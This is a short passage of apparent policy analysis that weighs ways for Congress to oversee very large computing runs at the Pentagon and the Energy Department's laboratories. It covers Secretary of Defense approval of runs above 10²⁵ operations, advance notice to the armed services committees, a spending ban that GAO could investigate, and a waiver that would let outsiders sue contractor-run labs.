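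A direct duty on the Pentagon would fit the military cluster well, but it would not cover Argonne or Los Alamos, which belong to the Energy Department. The defence policy bill could require the Secretary of Defense to personally approve every run above 10²⁵ operations and tell the armed services committees beforehand. That would take a few lines and would not depend on any state proving an injury. If Congress added a permanent spending ban, GAO could investigate a breach. The full waiver would add most at the contractor-run laboratories, where an outsider has someone to sue.
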